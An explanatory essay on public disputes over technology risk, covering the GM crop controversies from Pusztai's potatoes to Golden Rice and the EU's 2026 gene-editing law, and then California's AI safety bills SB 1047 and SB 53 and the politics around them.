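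The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, sent the available data to six anonymous reviewers, whose severe criticisms appeared in its *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999). The modified potatoes had almost 20% less protein than the ordinary ones, so the rats eating them in the 110-day trial got a protein supplement. Either the shortage or the supplement could have affected the rats' organs. As far as the reviewers could tell, the people measuring the organs knew which rats had eaten what. The groups were small, and the team had made many comparisons without suitable statistics.

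Making many comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. If an experimenter makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The figure for Pusztai's data would differ because measurements on the same rat are not independent, but a few odd results were to be expected even if the potatoes were harmless.

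The Royal Society found no convincing evidence of harm in the data, but said that this did not rule harm out and that only better research could settle the matter. In October 1999 The Lancet, a leading medical journal, published part of the work, a paper by Pusztai and the pathologist Stanley Ewen on changes in the rats' gut lining. The reviewers had asked for three rounds of revision and still disagreed about the paper, according to a report reposted by IATP, an American farm-policy institute. In another story reposted by IATP, the journal's editor, Richard Horton, said publication was "not a vindication" of Pusztai's earlier claims. The Royal Society's president objected that no control group had eaten a low-protein diet without GM potatoes, according to edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research*. Horton told The Guardian that a senior scientist had phoned to warn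 him that he could lose his job if he published the paper. The scientist confirmed the call but denied making a threat.

Campaigners such as Friends of the Earth took up Pusztai's cause while most of the scientific establishment attacked him, according to a BBC account reprinted by the Macau Daily Times. He said he had favoured the technology and expected the potatoes to pass, which would make him an insider in Russell's sense. Much of his treatment looks like punishment for disloyalty, particularly the ban on speaking and the seizure of his data, which stopped him from defending or correcting his claim. The criticism of his experiment was different, because he had told millions of viewers something his data could not support, and colleagues would have been right to say so whichever side it helped. The next researcher with a worrying result, perhaps a sound one, may remember only what happened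 to Pusztai.

### Europe stops approving crops

The broadcast came at a bad time for the industry. In March 1996 British ministers, who had insisted for years that beef was safe, announced that BSE ("mad cow disease") had probably given people a fatal brain disease. American GM soybeans, mixed in with ordinary ones, began arriving in Europe that autumn. BSE has nothing to do with genetic engineering, but it gave people good reason to discount official assurances about food, so repeating those assurances would not persuade them.

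BSE explains only part of the opposition to GM food. From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold a tomato purée, clearly labelled as genetically modified, that cost less than its rivals, and it sold well for over two years. Sales collapsed only after the publicity of late 1998. By then the Iceland chain had removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food, and in 1999 its larger competitors did the same. They lost little by doing so. The purée had offered shoppers a lower price, but the GM soybeans had been engineered to tolerate weedkiller, which mainly benefited farmers, so shoppers who saw no benefit to themselves had no reason to accept even a tiny risk.

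In 1999, a company wanting to sell a GM crop in the EU applied to one national government. If another government objected, approval needed a qualified majority, with larger countries having more votes. In June that year, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Approval needed 62 of the member states' 87 votes, so 26 votes could block it, and the five countries had 30. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have approved applications when governments were deadlocked, but it refrained.

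By 2003 the EU had approved no new genetically modified (GM) products since October 1998, though it had never formally adopted a ban. That year the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU "categorically denied" that a moratorium existed, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary by the Office of the US Trade Representative. In September 2006 the WTO's panel found that a moratorium had been in force from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay. In an earlier draft of the ruling, the panel counted 24 delayed products and found that countries which had banned EU-approved crops lacked sufficient scientific evidence, according to IISD, a research institute. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. The EU had already ended the moratorium in 2004 by approving a sweet maize.

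*European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes the moratorium as a political decision to wait for a more rigorous system. The EU did create one, setting up a food safety authority and requiring labels on food with more than 0.9% GM content in any ingredient. If the five governments had only been waiting for better rules, and not rejecting the technology, the dispute should have ended there. But governments remained deadlocked over new crops, and in 2015 the EU let each country ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, which more than half did. The only GM crop that EU farmers still plant is one insect-resistant maize, grown mostly in Spain, although their livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soy. So Cameron's advisers had some grounds for calling the European rules overly restrictive.

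Safety research continued despite the dispute. Between 1999 and 2003 the British government paid for trials on more than 200 fields to see how weedkiller-tolerant crops affected wildlife. Activists tore up some trial crops, and a jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace protesters of criminal damage after they attacked one in Norfolk. The trials still produced results, which were awkward for both sides. Fields of modified beet and oilseed rape had fewer weed seeds and insects than ordinary ones. The reverse was true of maize, where farmers were treating the ordinary crop with a harsher weedkiller.

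### Seeds that kill their own offspring

Campaigners often warned that modified genes would spread to neighbouring fields and wild plants. In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta & Pine Land, a cotton-seed company, received a patent on a design for plants whose seeds would not grow, which could have limited this spread. RAFI, a Canadian campaign group now called ETC Group, named the technology "terminator".

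In this design, the plant carries a toxin gene that becomes active only when a seed is nearly ripe. A stretch of DNA blocks that gene, so the company can breed the plant normally and multiply its stock. The plant also carries a gene for an enzyme that can cut out the block, and a repressor that keeps the enzyme from being made. Just before selling the seed, the company soaks it in a chemical that disables the repressor. The seed then makes the enzyme, which removes the block. The farmer's crop grows as usual, but the toxin kills the embryo in each new seed, so the farmer can sell the grain but can't grow another crop from it.

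Pollen from such a crop would carry the working toxin gene. Suppose modified pollen fertilizes one in 100 seeds in a neighbour's field. Without the terminator, all of those seeds carry modified genes into the next generation. If the terminator fails 5% of the time, only one in 2,000 of the field's seeds does, but the neighbour also loses about 1% of the seeds he saved for planting.

The main objection to sterile seed was that it would make farmers dependent on seed companies. According to Halweil's *Monsanto drops the terminator*, Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, raised this with Monsanto's board in June 1999 because an estimated 80% of farmers in Africa, Asia and Latin America rely on saved seed. Defenders could reply that nobody would force farmers to buy sterile seed, and that many already buy new hybrid maize seed every year because saved hybrid seed grows poorly.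 That reply is weaker where one company dominates the market, or where a farmer gets sterile grain without knowing it is sterile.

That October, Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta & Pine Land, agreed not to commercialize sterile seeds (Shapiro, *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President*, 1999). Its chief executive told Conway that the technology was speculative and at least five years from any sale. He described its purpose as protecting companies' investment, with possible agronomic benefits, and did not mention keeping modified genes from spreading.

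This makes the episode a poor example of opponents rejecting a fix, since nobody was seriously offering one. Monsanto would have given up an unproven product that had become an embarrassment, and Graham notes in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle* that the company's share price was suffering too. A fairer test came in 2006, when the EU began funding research on reversible sterility to keep modified genes from spreading. ETC Group opposed that as well, arguing that no such system would be reliable and that companies would use it to control seed. Both objections are reasonable on their own, but if a group fears the spread of modified genes and also opposes research on stopping it, the only remedy left is to abandon the crops.

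Conway does not fit Russell's picture of the honest insider. He supported crop biotechnology, and his foundation had paid for some of it. He directly criticized Monsanto, the industry's most valuable company, and Shapiro thanked him and did what he asked. The concession earned Monsanto little goodwill from its opponents. ETC Group's *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) announced that Monsanto had given up its "suicide seeds" but warned farmers that the company was still working on related technologies.

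### Golden Rice

The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A. Rice plants make beta-carotene, but not in the grain that people eat. Golden Rice has added genes that make it there, which turns the grain yellow. Lack of vitamin A blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within 12 months, according to World Health Organization figures cited in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. The version developed for the Philippines should supply up to half of a young child's average vitamin A requirement, according to *Golden Rice Now Approved for Commercial Planting in the Philippines* (2021) by ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops.

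The first Golden Rice, announced in 2000, contained very little beta-carotene. Greenpeace calculated that an adult would have to eat about nine kilograms of cooked rice a day to get enough vitamin A from it. This was a fair criticism, and scientists at the seed company Syngenta answered it in 2005 with a version containing up to 23 times as much beta-carotene. Greenpeace still opposed the rice, which suggests that the low dose was never its main objection. It also argued that a better diet would address the cause of the deficiency.

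Supporters often blame activists for the long delay in introducing Golden Rice, and protesters did destroy a Philippine test plot in 2013. But as late as 2016, researchers also could not get the rice to yield as much as the varieties farmers already grew, according to the World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016), which also called the likely effect on children's health unclear.

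Researchers on the pro side also did some damage to their own cause. In 2012 a team led from Tufts University reported that Golden Rice gave Chinese schoolchildren a good supply of vitamin A. The researchers had not properly told the parents that the rice was genetically modified, and the journal retracted the paper in 2015 over the lack of consent. The nutritional result may well be right, but the researchers needed the public to trust them, and they had concealed what parents would most have wanted to know.

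The Philippine regulator approved Golden Rice for planting on 21 July 2021, according to *Filipinos soon to plant and eat Golden Rice* by PhilRice, the state institute that developed the rice with the International Rice Research Institute. In October 2022, fourteen petitioners, including Greenpeace and the farmers' network MASIPAG, challenged the rice in the Supreme Court, along with an eggplant engineered to make a protein that kills its main insect pest. The Supreme Court referred the case to the Court of Appeals, which on 17 April 2024 revoked the rice's planting permit and halted work on the eggplant. The Court of Appeals found that conflicting scientific views created "potentially severe and grave threats", and barred planting until the government submitted proof of safety.

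Philippine environmental law lets courts apply the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to leave a possible harm unchecked. Rulings then depend heavily on how much certainty a court requires. No amount of testing can show that a food will never harm anyone, just as 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe could not show that the risk of one was as low as one in a million. A court can never get full certainty, but it may get particular missing tests if it asks for them.

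The opponents told the regulator that the field trials were badly designed, that nobody had done feeding tests, and that an Indian study had found the beta-carotene degraded quickly in storage. The Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) lists their letters and requests for a hearing going back to 2017. Greenpeace said the regulator had not heard its objections.

An earlier lawsuit shows how such a case can both help and hinder safety work. In 2013 the Court of Appeals ordered a stop to field trials of the same eggplant, and in 2015 the Supreme Court agreed. In July 2016 the Supreme Court set that decision aside because the trials had already finished. It said that a ruling against them would needlessly block further research and testing, the only way to answer the petitioners' questions. But the lawsuit also led the government to replace its old rules with stricter ones after the 2015 decision.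 The new rules adopted international guidelines for risk assessment, put permit applications online and barred expert reviewers from working for companies with applications pending.

By the time of the 2024 ruling, farmers had begun planting Golden Rice in seven provinces. PhilRice appealed, and the case was still before the Supreme Court in April 2026, according to the Australian National University's *Opening pathways to transformative change* (2026). Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, from June, mentions Supreme Court rulings on the crop, but these may be the lower court's rulings. Philippine farmers grow GM maize on 741,000 hectares, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), so the country has not rejected the technology. In April 2026 the regulator approved a second GM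 rice, rich in iron and zinc. MASIPAG asked for its immediate suspension, arguing that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which new seeds would not fix.

Supporters of genetically modified crops have also held training for judges. At the end of September 2026, ISAAA and CropLife Philippines, an industry group, ran a two-day seminar on crop biotechnology for members of the judiciary, including representatives of both courts in the Golden Rice case. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) presents the seminar as a way to help judges understand the science. The listed speakers on Bt maize, health and economics all described benefits or safety, and judges who heard only them would know little about why people objected to the crops.

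### A bad study and a careful review

In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published photographs of rats with huge tumours after two years on a diet of GM maize or the weedkiller Roundup. Each group had only ten rats of each sex, from a strain that commonly develops tumours in old age. Reporters who wanted an early copy of the paper had to promise not to show it to other scientists. Opponents of GM food embraced the study, and Kenya banned GM imports within weeks, partly because of it. The journal retracted the paper in 2013 as inconclusive, though its editor found no fraud. Company emails later showed that Monsanto had encouraged scientists to write to the journal criticising the study, which gave Séralini's supporters a reason to distrust the retraction. The EU then paid for a much larger two-year study of the same kind of maize, which found no harm, according to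 results published in 2019.

The most thorough assessment is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The committee examined about 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than others. It also compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little. It found no pattern that GM food could explain. This comparison could reveal a large effect but might miss a small one, since the two populations differ in many other ways.

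The committee was more critical of some of the industry's other claims. GM crops had cut losses to pests, but national figures showed no sign that they had made American yields grow faster. Weeds had evolved resistance to glyphosate, the active ingredient of Roundup, and had become a serious problem in many places. Monsanto scientists had written in 1997 that such resistance was unlikely to become common. That was probably an honest mistake, but it suited a company that sold both the weedkiller and the seeds that tolerate it. Insect resistance was less of a problem where farmers planted refuges, strips of ordinary crop in which susceptible insects survive and breed with resistant ones. American regulators required refuges for insect-resistant cotton from the start, but made them a general rule for insect-resistant maize only from the 2000 season, so growers were using this safeguard while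 the dispute over GM crops was still going on.

The committee left open whether GM foods have subtle or long-term effects on health, because these are hard to detect for any food, and many of the animal studies were small. It wanted regulators to judge a new crop by its characteristics rather than the technique that produced it. Critics later pointed out that the report did not disclose several committee members' financial ties to the industry.

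### Divided, but not by party

In a 2015 report by the Pew Research Center, 88% of members of a large American scientific society said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. The 51-point gap was the widest on any issue Pew asked about, including evolution and climate change. Many of these scientists worked in unrelated fields and were probably relying on colleagues' findings rather than their own.

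Some people may oppose GM food whatever the evidence about its risks. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016) surveyed a representative sample of Americans and found that 64% opposed GM food. Of these opponents, 71% said that it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how minor the risks. Scott and colleagues called this absolute moral opposition and linked it to disgust. If they are right, a safer crop would change few of these people's minds, and Russell's claim that the anti side treats a technology as evil in itself would be close to literally true. But someone who agrees to ban GM food "no matter how minor the risks" may not believe that the risks could be minor. Edward Royzman and colleagues (2017) also found that fear predicted the opposition better than disgust did, and more information could in principle reduce fear.

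In a 2019 paper in Nature Human Behaviour, Philip Fernbach and colleagues, including Scott, Inbar and Rozin, reported surveys of more than 2,000 people in the United States, France and Germany. The more extreme people's opposition to GM food was, the more they claimed to understand it and the lower they scored on a test of general science. The test contained true-or-false items such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, so it measured schooling more than knowledge of crops, and a person can object to seed patents without knowing any physics. Field found the opposite among AI experts, where knowing a technical argument went with more worry, so concern about a technology is not always a sign of ignorance.

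Fernbach and colleagues found a similar pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change, perhaps because people's views on climate depend more on their political group than on how much they think they know. American parties gave people little guidance on GM food. In a 2016 Pew survey, about four in ten Republicans and four in ten Democrats said GM food was worse for health than other food. That July, members of both parties in Congress supported a national labelling law that overrode a stricter one in Vermont. It passed the House by 306 votes to 117 and the Senate by 63 to 30. A technology can evidently have committed opponents and defenders for decades without becoming a party issue.

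### The EU's new rules

Gene editing, which can make small changes at chosen places in a plant's own DNA, gave European governments a chance to reconsider how they regulate genetically modified crops. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants counted as GMOs and so fell under the EU's strict GMO rules. Negotiators agreed on a new law in December 2025, and the European Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026. The law will apply from 2028. It divides gene-edited plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026).

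| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | Those with larger or more complex changes |
| Before sale | A check that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorization |
| Labels | On seed only, with a public database of varieties | On products, with full tracing |
| National bans on growing | No | Yes |
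| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Plants engineered to tolerate weedkiller or to make a known insecticide can't enter category 1, however small the change. Those two traits dominated the first generation of GM crops, so supporters of gene editing gave up the products that campaigners had attacked most and got an easier route to market for most of what they wanted. The law also requires companies to declare relevant patents and calls for a study of how patents affect breeders and farmers, which was the worry behind the terminator dispute.

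Copa and Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, called the vote a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Inf'OGM (2026), a French publication critical of GM crops, says the vote deregulates the vast majority of new GMOs. The critics' best argument is the loss of food labels, since the five governments stopped approvals in 1999 largely to get labelling. Shoppers who want to avoid category 1 plants will have to buy organic food, in which the law allows only accidental or unavoidable traces of them.

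## California's AI safety bill SB 1047

European governments adopted their strictest rules on GM crops only after the crops were on sale. In 2024 California's legislature tried to act earlier with AI. Its bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of models larger than any yet released to test them for catastrophic dangers. People argued over the bill for nearly eight months, largely about whether such rules would protect the AI industry or stifle it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed a narrower bill a year later.

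### How the two sides got their names

By 2024 people in the industry already had names for the two sides. After signers of the March 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had worried about uncontrollable AI for two decades, argued in Time that a pause was too little and that "we need to shut it all down". In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research led to modern AI.

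Critics called people with such worries "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. The labels put Yudkowsky, who wanted AI development stopped, in the same group as Altman, whose company was leading it.

Their opponents named their own movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc. It began on Twitter in late 2022, when an anonymous account argued that the universe favours civilizations that capture and use ever more energy, and that AI is the next step. According to Justen, investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan spread a milder version. They worried that governments would abuse safety rules, that large companies would use the rules to shut out small ones, and that every delay would lead to deaths.

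Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published his Techno-Optimist Manifesto in October 2023. He wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, and listed "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names for those ideas. He also wrote that deaths are "a form of murder" when AI could have prevented them but was held back, according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*.

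Delay can cause deaths if AI saves lives. But Andreessen counted the deaths from going too slowly and left out any from going too fast, so safety work could only look harmful. By his list, the reactor operators who inspect one another's plants through INPO would be promoting an enemy idea. A columnist in Fortune (2023) understood why he wanted to hit back at extreme critics of technology, but complained that he had also dismissed every position between theirs and his. Gary Marcus, who had founded two AI companies and called himself a techno-optimist, made Russell's complaint from inside the industry. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he objected to "casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy".

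### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who later ran for Congress, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. A data center capable of 10^20 operations a second, the minimum size covered by the bill's rules for computing providers, would need about 12 days at full capacity to do that much work. The bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

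The bill concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count.

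The main duties followed the life of a model:

- Before training it, the developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol that set out the tests and the conditions for a shutdown.
- Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release it.
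- From 2026, an independent auditor had to check compliance every year. The developer had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue a developer who broke these rules. For a first violation, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations 30%. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and then $30 million. A court could also award damages.

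If the bill had become law, it would have barred companies from retaliating against employees who reported a violation, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm even where the company had broken no law. The protection would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. It would have directly addressed the sign that Russell thought most harmful, the punishment of insiders who admit a problem.

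### How amendments narrowed it

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed the bill in April, when it included a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers. By August, Wiener had given up the division and much else. Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

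| Subject | Before the August amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence cases |
| Lying about compliance | Perjury, a crime | Existing law on false documents; no new criminal liability |
| Fines | Possible for unsafe practices that had harmed nobody | Only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
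| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a nine-member board |
| Safety protocols and audits | Full copies to the division | Redacted copies to the public; full copies to the attorney general on request |

The change to fines mattered most. Anthropic had asked for it, arguing that nobody yet knew which safety practices work best, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that it made the bill significantly less protective. Liability after the event can't cost a company more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $2 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and $50 million of safety work would remove the danger. The expected damage is $200 million, so the work is worth doing. But the company's own expected loss is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, so it saves money by skipping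 the work. The final bill only partly solved this problem, by letting the attorney general act on an imminent threat and ask a court for an order.

### Claims about the bill, and its text

Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is" and compared the two sides to the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, Andreessen Horowitz had set up a website to urge Californians to lobby against the bill, claiming it would let China take the lead in AI. Y Combinator, the startup investor that Tan runs, organized a letter in which startups said developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

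The jail claim was false under every version of the bill. The earlier text required a certificate under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly stating something untrue. Wiener (2024) wrote in a public letter on 1 July, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued more plausibly that officers would have to swear to the size and likelihood of harms that nobody could measure, and might fear prosecution for leaving one out. An ambitious prosecutor could conceivably have brought such a case, though perjury convictions are rare. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, but by then the jail claim had reached many startup founders.

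Other opponents said that developers would have to guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. The bill at the time required only reasonable assurance, and stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings thinks this misreading probably helped get the standard removed, which weakened the bill.

Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford University, said that the shutdown requirement, which critics called a "kill switch", would destroy open-source AI, because developers can't switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Her claim is harder to judge, because a June amendment had limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, but another line of the bill still mentioned "a covered model" without that limit. The final text settled the matter in favour of open-source developers, but they still faced some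 risk. Users can cheaply strip the safeguards from a downloadable model, and a jury might think that releasing a dangerous model for download showed a lack of reasonable care.

Li also said that the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs". The bill placed no duties on anyone who spent less than the thresholds, but it could have harmed them indirectly if large companies had stopped releasing models for others to build on.

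Supporters also got things wrong, but Brookings checked only the opponents' claims. In his July letter, Wiener said that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then followed, but the bill at that point allowed suits before any harm occurred. Even under the final version, injury to one person or damage to property was enough for a fine.

Wiener also said repeatedly that the bill didn't apply to startups. But the exemption depended on how much a model cost to train, whatever the company's age, and Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that several startups it funds had raised well over $100 million. The firm predicted that the thresholds would soon cover many more, since the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. That argument is weaker, because the bill covered only models that also cost more than $100 million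 to train. If the price of computing fell by half, a training run that used to cost $150 million would cost $75 million, and the bill would no longer cover it.

On another point, the firm read the bill more closely than Wiener, its author. He said that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving California because, like the state's privacy law, it covered any developer doing business there. The privacy law contains such a clause, but SB 1047's definition of a developer doesn't mention California.

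Supporters called the bill "light touch" because the large developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models. This made it fair to expect that testing would cost them little, but the promises were voluntary, and the bill added audits, a shutdown capability and fines.

### Who took which side

| Person or company | Position | Interest at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Against | Investments in AI startups |
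| OpenAI | Against; wanted federal rules instead | Would have had to comply |
| Google, Meta | Objected | Would have had to comply; Meta also released open models |
| Anthropic | For it only with amendments, then cautiously favourable | Would have had to comply |
| Elon Musk | Said California should probably pass it | His company xAI would have had to comply |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | For | No AI company to run; Hinton had left Google in 2023 |
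| Fei-Fei Li | Against | Was starting an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz |
| Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren | Against | Represented districts with many technology employers |

Camp membership predicts some of these positions. Hinton and Bengio had endorsed the statement on extinction, and developers who identified with effective accelerationism tried to organize opposition to the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. But Altman had also endorsed the statement, and his company, OpenAI, opposed the bill. OpenAI (2024) said it supported federal regulation, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of the state. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill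 will slow innovation* (2024) reported. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, said the push for federal rules was not in good faith, and OpenAI said they had mischaracterized its position, according to Digital Trends.

Commercial interest explains OpenAI, Google and Meta's opposition to the bill better than membership in a pro-AI or anti-AI camp does. According to ThePrint's summary, Meta complained that the bill would make California a bad place to develop AI. Commercial interest explains Musk's support less easily, since his own company would have borne the costs too, though rules that slow every developer can benefit one that is behind.

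Anthropic's assessment is the best evidence that the bill's content mattered, because a company defending its camp would hardly have been so tentative. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and what the company had asked for, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain.

Positions on the bill had little to do with party. The state senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May and by 29 to 9 in August. Senator Scott Wiener's office called the August vote bipartisan in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Pelosi, a former speaker of the US House of Representatives and a member of Wiener's party, called his bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Musk, who had just endorsed Donald Trump for president, supported it.

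### Objections from people who accept the risk

Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to because this one was moving so fast. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked him for the added flexibility but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

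Some of the investors' objections also deserved an answer from anyone who cares about safety. Andreessen Horowitz argued that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to apply. It also predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable danger, which would make the reports less informative. A third objection was that the law already forbids making bioweapons and attacking computer networks. But those laws punish the attacker, and don't require a model's developer to find out beforehand whether the model would help someone carry out an attack.

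Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message to regulating models by size. He wrote that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a bill covering only the largest "could give the public a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill's requirements did not depend on where people used a model, so a large system performing basic functions would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions.

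The first half of this argument supports adding rules for small models, but not dropping the rules for large ones. The second half is stronger, but a developer has to protect a model and plan its tests before anyone knows what it can do. The amount of computing is one of the few things known at that stage, so it works as a filter, and the tests then show which of the large models are dangerous.

Newsom vetoed the bill, but he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. Heavy lobbying may have influenced him more than his stated reasons did. In a statement released by Wiener's office, Calvin called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

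### The narrower law that followed

Newsom asked a group of experts to propose something better. Li, one of the best-known opponents of the first bill, was one of the group's three leaders and so helped to design the second. The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check those disclosures, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It cited the tobacco industry as a warning of what happens when companies withhold their own research on risks.

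Wiener turned much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, it requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
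|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Money threshold | Training cost above $100 million | Yearly revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
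| Largest fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 still identifies models by the computing used to train them, the feature Newsom had criticized most. It dropped the parts that could have stopped a release or cost a company a lot of money. His stated objection was therefore probably not the decisive one, either for him or for the companies. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed further AI bills in California, although two years earlier OpenAI had argued that such rules should be left to the federal government.

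What followed SB 1047 counts against the strongest form of Russell's thesis, that the two sides only shout and nobody works on the problem. People who had called for regulation gave up provisions they cared about, and an opponent helped write the replacement. Russell's anti-AI side, which thinks the risks can't be solved, is hard to find in this dispute. Wiener praised AI's potential throughout, and his bill set out how developers should test large models, which presupposes that they will keep building them. The behavior Russell describes came mainly from people who treated a proposal to reduce AI's risks as an attack on the technology.

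The compromise is weaker evidence on whether polarization harmed safety work. Publishing a protocol takes a company little effort, and it reduces risk only if the protocol is good and somebody notices when the company ignores it. California is also an easy test, because Democrats hold large majorities in both houses and Wiener could get a bill passed without persuading Republicans. And the long fight over SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 by making a disclosure law look moderate, much as the bitter hearings on emergency cooling ended in better reactor rules.

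Three and a half weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, published the commentary *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) on its website. It argued that AI policy seemed to be "negatively polarizing" along "accelerationist" and "safetyist" lines, with people taking positions because a group they dislike holds the opposite ones. The commentary called this a mistake that makes productive compromise impossible. "Impossible" is too strong, since the commentary also described SB 53, a compromise, as not very harmful and in many ways good.

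The commentary also argued that safetyists and accelerationists were too focused on each other to notice what defenders of the status quo were doing. It said safetyists were obsessed with the super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that accelerationists were about to launch, while accelerationists fretted about SB 53. It claimed that defenders of the status quo are nearly always the people who drive politics. This is one observer's impression, with no measurement behind it, but it is consistent with Newsom's record before he vetoed SB 1047. According to his veto message, he had signed more than a dozen other bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. Hardly anyone in either camp had fought over those bills.

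## The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes

While Californians argued over SB 1047, the British and American governments were already testing advanced models. Each had set up an AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 each dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name. Russell's account suggests that if that word had come to mark people as members of the anti-AI camp, the testing would have suffered too. But testing grew in Britain and continued on a small budget in the United States, though the public learned less about American models.

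### From Bletchley Park to Paris

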